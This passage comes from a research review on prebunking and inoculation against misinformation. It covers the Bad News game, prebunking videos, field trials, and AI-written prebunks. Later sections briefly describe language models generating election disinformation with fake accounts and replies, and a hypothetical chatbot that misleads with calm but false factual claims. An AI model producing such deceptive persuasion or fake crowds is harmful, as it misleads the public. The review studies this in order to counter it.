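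This casts doubt on the Indian result but doesn't explain it. If easier headlines had produced the original gain, the 74 people who saw them in the original order should have improved too, and they didn't. The headlines were older by then, and Iyengar and colleagues had recruited through universities rather than an online panel. Either difference might matter. Each test also contained only two true headlines, so a player's score depended heavily on those two.

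Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* may fail to improve discernment because it spends little time on what reliable news looks like. Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises after the game to give players feedback and discourage excessive suspicion. In an experiment with 2,558 people, discernment rose very slightly with the exercises (d = 0.06) and did not change significantly without them. Caution increased in both groups, but by less than half as much in the group that did the exercises.

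### The reply from the game's supporters

Van der Linden and his co-authors answered the critics with their own signal detection analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined data from 37,025 participants in 33 experiments and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment without increasing response bias.

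This is a serious reply because it applies the critics' own method to far more data. The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot after a lesson, adding more of them won't remove it. The finding also concerns games as a class, so it could be right even if *Bad News* itself does little to improve discernment.

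An earlier and broader meta-analysis has a similar limit. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu et al., 2023) included 42 studies and found that inoculation improved how well people discerned credible information, which 12 of the studies measured. But it combined games with other forms of inoculation. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, the studies included in both this meta-analysis and the 2023 reanalysis mostly showed lower trust in real news.

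### Why the analyses disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how discernment is measured. In their 2022 experiment with real posts, Roozenbeek and colleagues subtracted the average rating of misleading posts from that of genuine ones. The gap grew from 2.78 to 2.96 points, so they concluded that discernment had improved (d = 0.10). In a signal detection analysis of the same data, reported by Seabrooke and colleagues, discernment hardly changed (d = 0.02) and caution rose (d = 0.37). The warier player who went from 95% and 71% to 85% and 48% shows how both results can be correct. The signal detection result is the better measure of discernment, because caution alone can widen the gap between averages.

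The choice of posts can affect test scores more than the game does. In one *Go Viral!* experiment, people who had played *Tetris* were better at telling true posts from false ones a week later, presumably because the researchers had used different posts for the later test, and these were easier.

The wording of the question also matters, at least in principle. Most *Bad News* experiments asked how reliable a post was, the *Go Viral!* experiments asked how manipulative it was, and Graham's teams asked mainly about truth or accuracy. Someone who had learned the game's lesson might reasonably say that the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination was manipulative, hesitate to call it reliable and still judge it accurate. Lower accuracy ratings for true posts are therefore a clear mistake. Lower reliability ratings might be justified if the posts use the techniques,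 but Graham and colleagues did not check whether their true posts did.

However, question wording can't explain the whole dispute. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analyzed reliability ratings collected by the game's makers and found that players became more cautious but no more discerning. Roozenbeek and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the choice of question made little difference to people's answers.

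### How long the effect lasts

Maertens and colleagues (2021) followed players for up to 13 weeks, in experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe and reanalyse. In the first, people rated posts straight after playing and again one, five and 13 weeks later. At 13 weeks, trust in the misleading posts had still fallen more among *Bad News* players than among *Tetris* players. In the second, participants rated posts straight after playing and not again until nine weeks later, when the effect had become negligible.

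The extra rounds of rating most likely helped players remember the lesson, so Roozenbeek and colleagues say that the effect can last 13 weeks if players get regular "booster shots". These boosters were further tests rather than new lessons. Fewer than 60 *Bad News* players completed each experiment.

In the reanalysis, discernment did not change significantly at any point in either experiment. Players who were tested repeatedly were still more cautious after 13 weeks, but among those who were not, the caution had largely worn off by week nine. The repeated testing may therefore have prolonged players' caution without improving their discernment.

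## Tests outside the game and on AI-generated content

*Bad News* teaches only people who choose to play it. Short videos can reach many others because they can run as advertisements, and researchers have tested several sets of them. The results need to be separated by outcome, because viewers may learn to name a technique without judging posts any better, or judge posts better without changing what they share.

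### The first five videos

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and three colleagues made five 90-second videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). They tested each on about 1,080 Americans, half of whom watched a video about freezer burn instead. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, each randomly chosen to be either manipulative or neutral on the same subject.

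The table gives the effect (Cohen's d) on the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. The DEPICT matches are approximate. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Technique in the video | Nearest in DEPICT | Recognising the technique | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | Emotion | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent argument | None | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
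| False dichotomy | None | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | Polarization | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attack | Discrediting | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The gains in recognition were two to three times as large as the gains in trust, which is unsurprising because the recognition question asked about the technique viewers had just learned. None of the questions asked whether a post was true, and some of the manipulative posts made no false claim. The researchers also blacked out the name and picture on every post, so this design could not test impersonation. The result for emotion is at least solid, since a repeat with 1,068 people a year later found somewhat larger effects on all three measures.

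*Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the DEPICT list. Two of its six videos covered polarization and conspiracy theories. A third covered fake experts, which resembles impersonation, and a fourth covered whataboutism (answering an accusation by accusing somebody else), which resembles discrediting. The other two covered the straw man (a distorted version of an opponent's argument) and moving the goalposts (changing what counts as proof once an argument has been challenged).

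Each of the six videos made people more suspicious of manipulative posts that used its technique. But only the polarization video (d = 0.20) and the straw man video (d = 0.23) significantly improved people's ability to tell those posts from neutral ones. The conspiracy video's effect on this ability (0.17) was not significant in the main analysis, though it just reached significance in a supplementary one. The goalposts video raised suspicion of neutral posts (0.19) almost as much as suspicion of manipulative ones (0.23).

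The lessons also carried over to other techniques, sometimes unexpectedly. People who had watched the straw man video were better at judging whataboutism posts than people who had watched the whataboutism video. The polarization video helped people judge posts that used fake experts, but the fake experts video did not. Biddlestone and colleagues reasonably count such results as cross-protection, but the results also suggest that some viewers became more alert to bad arguments in general, and that it mattered less which technique they had learned.

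### A test in 12 European countries

Before the 2024 European elections, a campaign by Google and its partners showed more than 120 million YouTube users videos on scapegoating, discrediting and decontextualization (removing information from its context). In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) then tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

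The discrediting video teaches one of the six techniques directly. People who saw its 50-second version were better at identifying discrediting in posts that used it (d = 0.21), but worse at recognising that neutral posts used no technique (d = −0.13), so they raised more false alarms. All the other videos had the same side effect, which the researchers labelled "backfired" in their summary.

The study nevertheless reports that every video improved "technique discernment". This result comes from the formula, which subtracts the percentage of correct answers on neutral posts from the percentage of correct answers on manipulative posts. Someone who answered every question correctly would score 100 − 100 = 0, while someone who saw discrediting in every post would score 100 − 0 = 100. Extra false alarms therefore raise the score, so the reported gains of up to 0.38 are not evidence of better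 discernment.

The results were more encouraging on the other measure, in which people rated how manipulative each post was. The long discrediting video raised their ratings of manipulative posts (0.13) and left their ratings of neutral ones about the same, so the gap between the two widened by 0.12. The effect is small, but it looks more like better judgement than general suspicion. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice question may have confused people because it always included two techniques that the videos had not explained.

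Willingness to share manipulative posts hardly changed. The discrediting video improved "sharing decisions" only because it made people more willing to share neutral posts (0.15). The long scapegoating video made people slightly more willing to share manipulative posts too (0.07).

The decontextualization video is interesting because DEPICT leaves out cherry-picking and missing context. Viewers got better at spotting the technique (0.32), so spotting it may be easier to teach than Williams's objection suggests. However, one test item described a peaceful photograph under the headline "Violent protest against the law!" The mismatch is obvious, whereas a cherry-picked story may give no such clue.

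### Advertisements on YouTube and Instagram

For the 2022 paper, the team also tested the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies outside the laboratory, where no researcher asks people to watch the whole video. The videos ran as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, 11,432 viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used, as did 11,200 similar people who had not seen the video. The viewers answered correctly slightly more often. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, the counterpart of d for percentages, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. It was 0.05 for emotional language, the only one of the two techniques that is in DEPICT.

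Every test headline used one of the techniques, so the trial could not detect false alarms. One of the emotional headlines described a story about an airline as "SO heartwarming". A viewer who labelled this emotional language was right, but had not identified any misinformation.

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a far larger effect on Instagram. They showed young British adults a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example. Afterwards, 59.6% of the viewers who answered a poll identified the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, though the respondents were probably different people.

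This result deserves less weight than its size suggests. Only users who had watched at least half the video could take the poll, so the viewers may already have been more interested in the subject, and Instagram's advertising system did not allow full randomization. The poll had one headline and two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The control group's 38% may therefore be due as much to the question as to the users. There was also no neutral headline, so someone who chose the answer that matched the video would have been right.

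### Sharing on Twitter

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, measured people's behaviour rather than their ability to recognise manipulation. In two preregistered studies, they ran the emotional-language video as a Twitter advertisement aimed at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in posts or retweets. In the first study, 0.47% of tweets with links pointed to unreliable sites in both the treatment and control groups.

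The studies were very unlikely to detect an effect, even if the video worked. For privacy reasons, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list and filled the remaining places with similar accounts. About a quarter of the targeted users then watched. At most 7.5% of the people in the treatment group therefore saw the video, and nobody knows which ones. If it made each viewer share 10% fewer unreliable links, the group's figure would fall from 0.47% to about 0.467%, a difference that ordinary variation would easily hide. Roozenbeek and colleagues rightly refuse to call their result a true null.

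They also explain why even a perfect trial might find little effect. Most people share only a tiny fraction of what they see. Many who share misinformation do it for partisan reasons or out of habit, and a lesson in spotting manipulation gives them no reason to stop. The lesson can only prevent people from sharing misinformation by mistake, and only while they remember it. One quiz they discuss, "Spot the Troll", appeared to change behaviour for a week, but people who took it retweeted less of everything. This could be the same general caution that critics found among *Bad News* players.

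### Misinformation written by AI

AI seems to strengthen the case for teaching techniques. A language model can invent new falsehoods faster than anyone can refute them, but if it keeps using the old techniques, one lesson covers all of its output. Van der Linden and his co-authors made the general argument in the 2022 video paper, writing that recurring techniques allow inoculation "without prior knowledge of specific misleading content". On this view, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the post.

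Guo and colleagues tested a lesson using false claims that were all written by a language model, and found no significant gain in people's judgement. But their lesson was not DEPICT, and the researchers who tested the videos wrote or adapted their own posts, so neither line of work shows how well the six techniques prepare people for AI-written content.

Research on AI persuasion gives a more specific reason for doubt. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the number of factual claims that language models made in political conversations with people's attitudes afterwards. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both human and AI persuaders. Much of AI's advantage over human experts appears to come from the volume of information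 it provides.

DEPICT would not catch this kind of persuasion. For example, a resident of Northbridge might ask a chatbot about the water. The chatbot replies politely that the company took 4,000 samples last year, that 37 exceeded the legal limit for lead, that the government relaxed the limit in 2019 and that two neighbouring towns have since changed supplier. Two of these claims could be false. But the reply attacks nobody, frightens nobody and mentions no secret elite, so the resident could check it for all six techniques, find none and still be misled.

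That does not make the six techniques obsolete. A post in a crowded feed still has to win attention, which outrage does well, whereas someone talking to a chatbot is already paying attention. But the approach's first claim, that the techniques recur, doesn't guarantee that a fixed list will keep covering the methods that matter most. A propagandist used to need hours to assemble a calm, fact-heavy argument for each reader, and AI can now produce one in seconds.

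### Fake accounts and fake crowds

Impersonation with AI-generated content is the same technique, but the clues that could expose it disappear. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* divides such an operation into four stages. A model writes a false news article, invents social media accounts to spread it, writes their posts about it and then writes replies to those posts. This combines impersonation with false amplification, because the posts and replies create the illusion that the public is interested.

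Checking an account helps less when AI has given it a plausible biography and friends who reply. The lesson that accounts may be fake still holds, but readers are less able to tell which ones are, and may end up distrusting genuine strangers too. Platforms are better placed to find fake accounts because they can see when and from where accounts post.

In the first experiment of *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people read a misleading AI-written article about trickle-down economics. Warning them beforehand that generative AI can make mistakes lowered their trust in the information but did not significantly reduce their reliance on it. The warning was about the source and did not teach people manipulation techniques. Still, most *Bad News* experiments measured only how reliable people found a post, so this result is a reason not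 to assume that lower ratings mean less influence.

### Letting AI write the prebunks

One argument for teaching techniques is that nobody can refute every falsehood in advance. Van der Linden helped to weaken that argument with a study he co-wrote, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model wrote issue-based prebunks of five rumours about American elections. A version appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026.

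The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a set of facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency and an article promoting a rumour. They revised their instructions until the model produced a good prebunk of the voter-fraud rumour, then reused them for the other four rumours. In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk or an AI-written article about remote work. All then read an article from the right-wing website Breitbart that promoted the rumour.

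| | Belief before (0–10) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunk | 4.85 | 4.78 |
| Unrelated article | 4.89 | 5.32 |

The prebunk mostly worked by stopping the Breitbart article from persuading people. The difference of about half a point (d = 0.23) was smaller a week later but still significant, and it held for Republicans, Democrats and independents. Belief in a rumour about fraudulent voter rolls, the clearest case, rose by 1.01 points without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one. The prebunks also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.2 points, but this increase had faded after a week.

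These results are useful, partly because the study measured belief in a false claim after people had read a persuasive case for it, while most tests of technique training only measure ratings of short posts. But the conditions were favourable, because the model had seen the article that participants were about to read, and they read it minutes after the prebunk. Linegar and colleagues also planned to test whether a prebunk of one rumour lowered belief in the other four, which would have helped in comparing the two kinds of inoculation, but they left this out of the 2024 paper for lack of space.

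In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar describes the purely AI-written prebunks as "just as effective" as those that received human feedback. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The team did not preregister the comparison, and it compared the only human-reviewed prebunk, on voter fraud, with prebunks of other rumours. The study found no significant difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. It also included no prebunks written entirely by people.

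Even so, writing is no longer the main obstacle. Savat (2026) explains in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that experts used to spend considerable time on each new rumour, which is impractical during an election. Now they can do most of the work once, on the instructions. Someone must still notice the rumour and supply reliable facts, and Sinclair told Caltech that verified information remains expensive to produce. It can also disappear, and the government web page that supplied the facts for the experiment is no longer online.

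Delivery is the larger remaining cost. The YouTube campaign paid about five cents per view, so a million views of one video on a manipulation technique would cost about $50,000. At the same price, showing a million people prebunks of 20 different rumours would cost $1 million, even if AI wrote them for free, and each person would have to watch all 20. Technique training therefore still has an advantage when there are many rumours and nobody can predict which will spread. When a few predictable rumours do most of the damage, as in an election, prebunking each one now looks practical, and it doesn't depend on the rumours using any particular technique.
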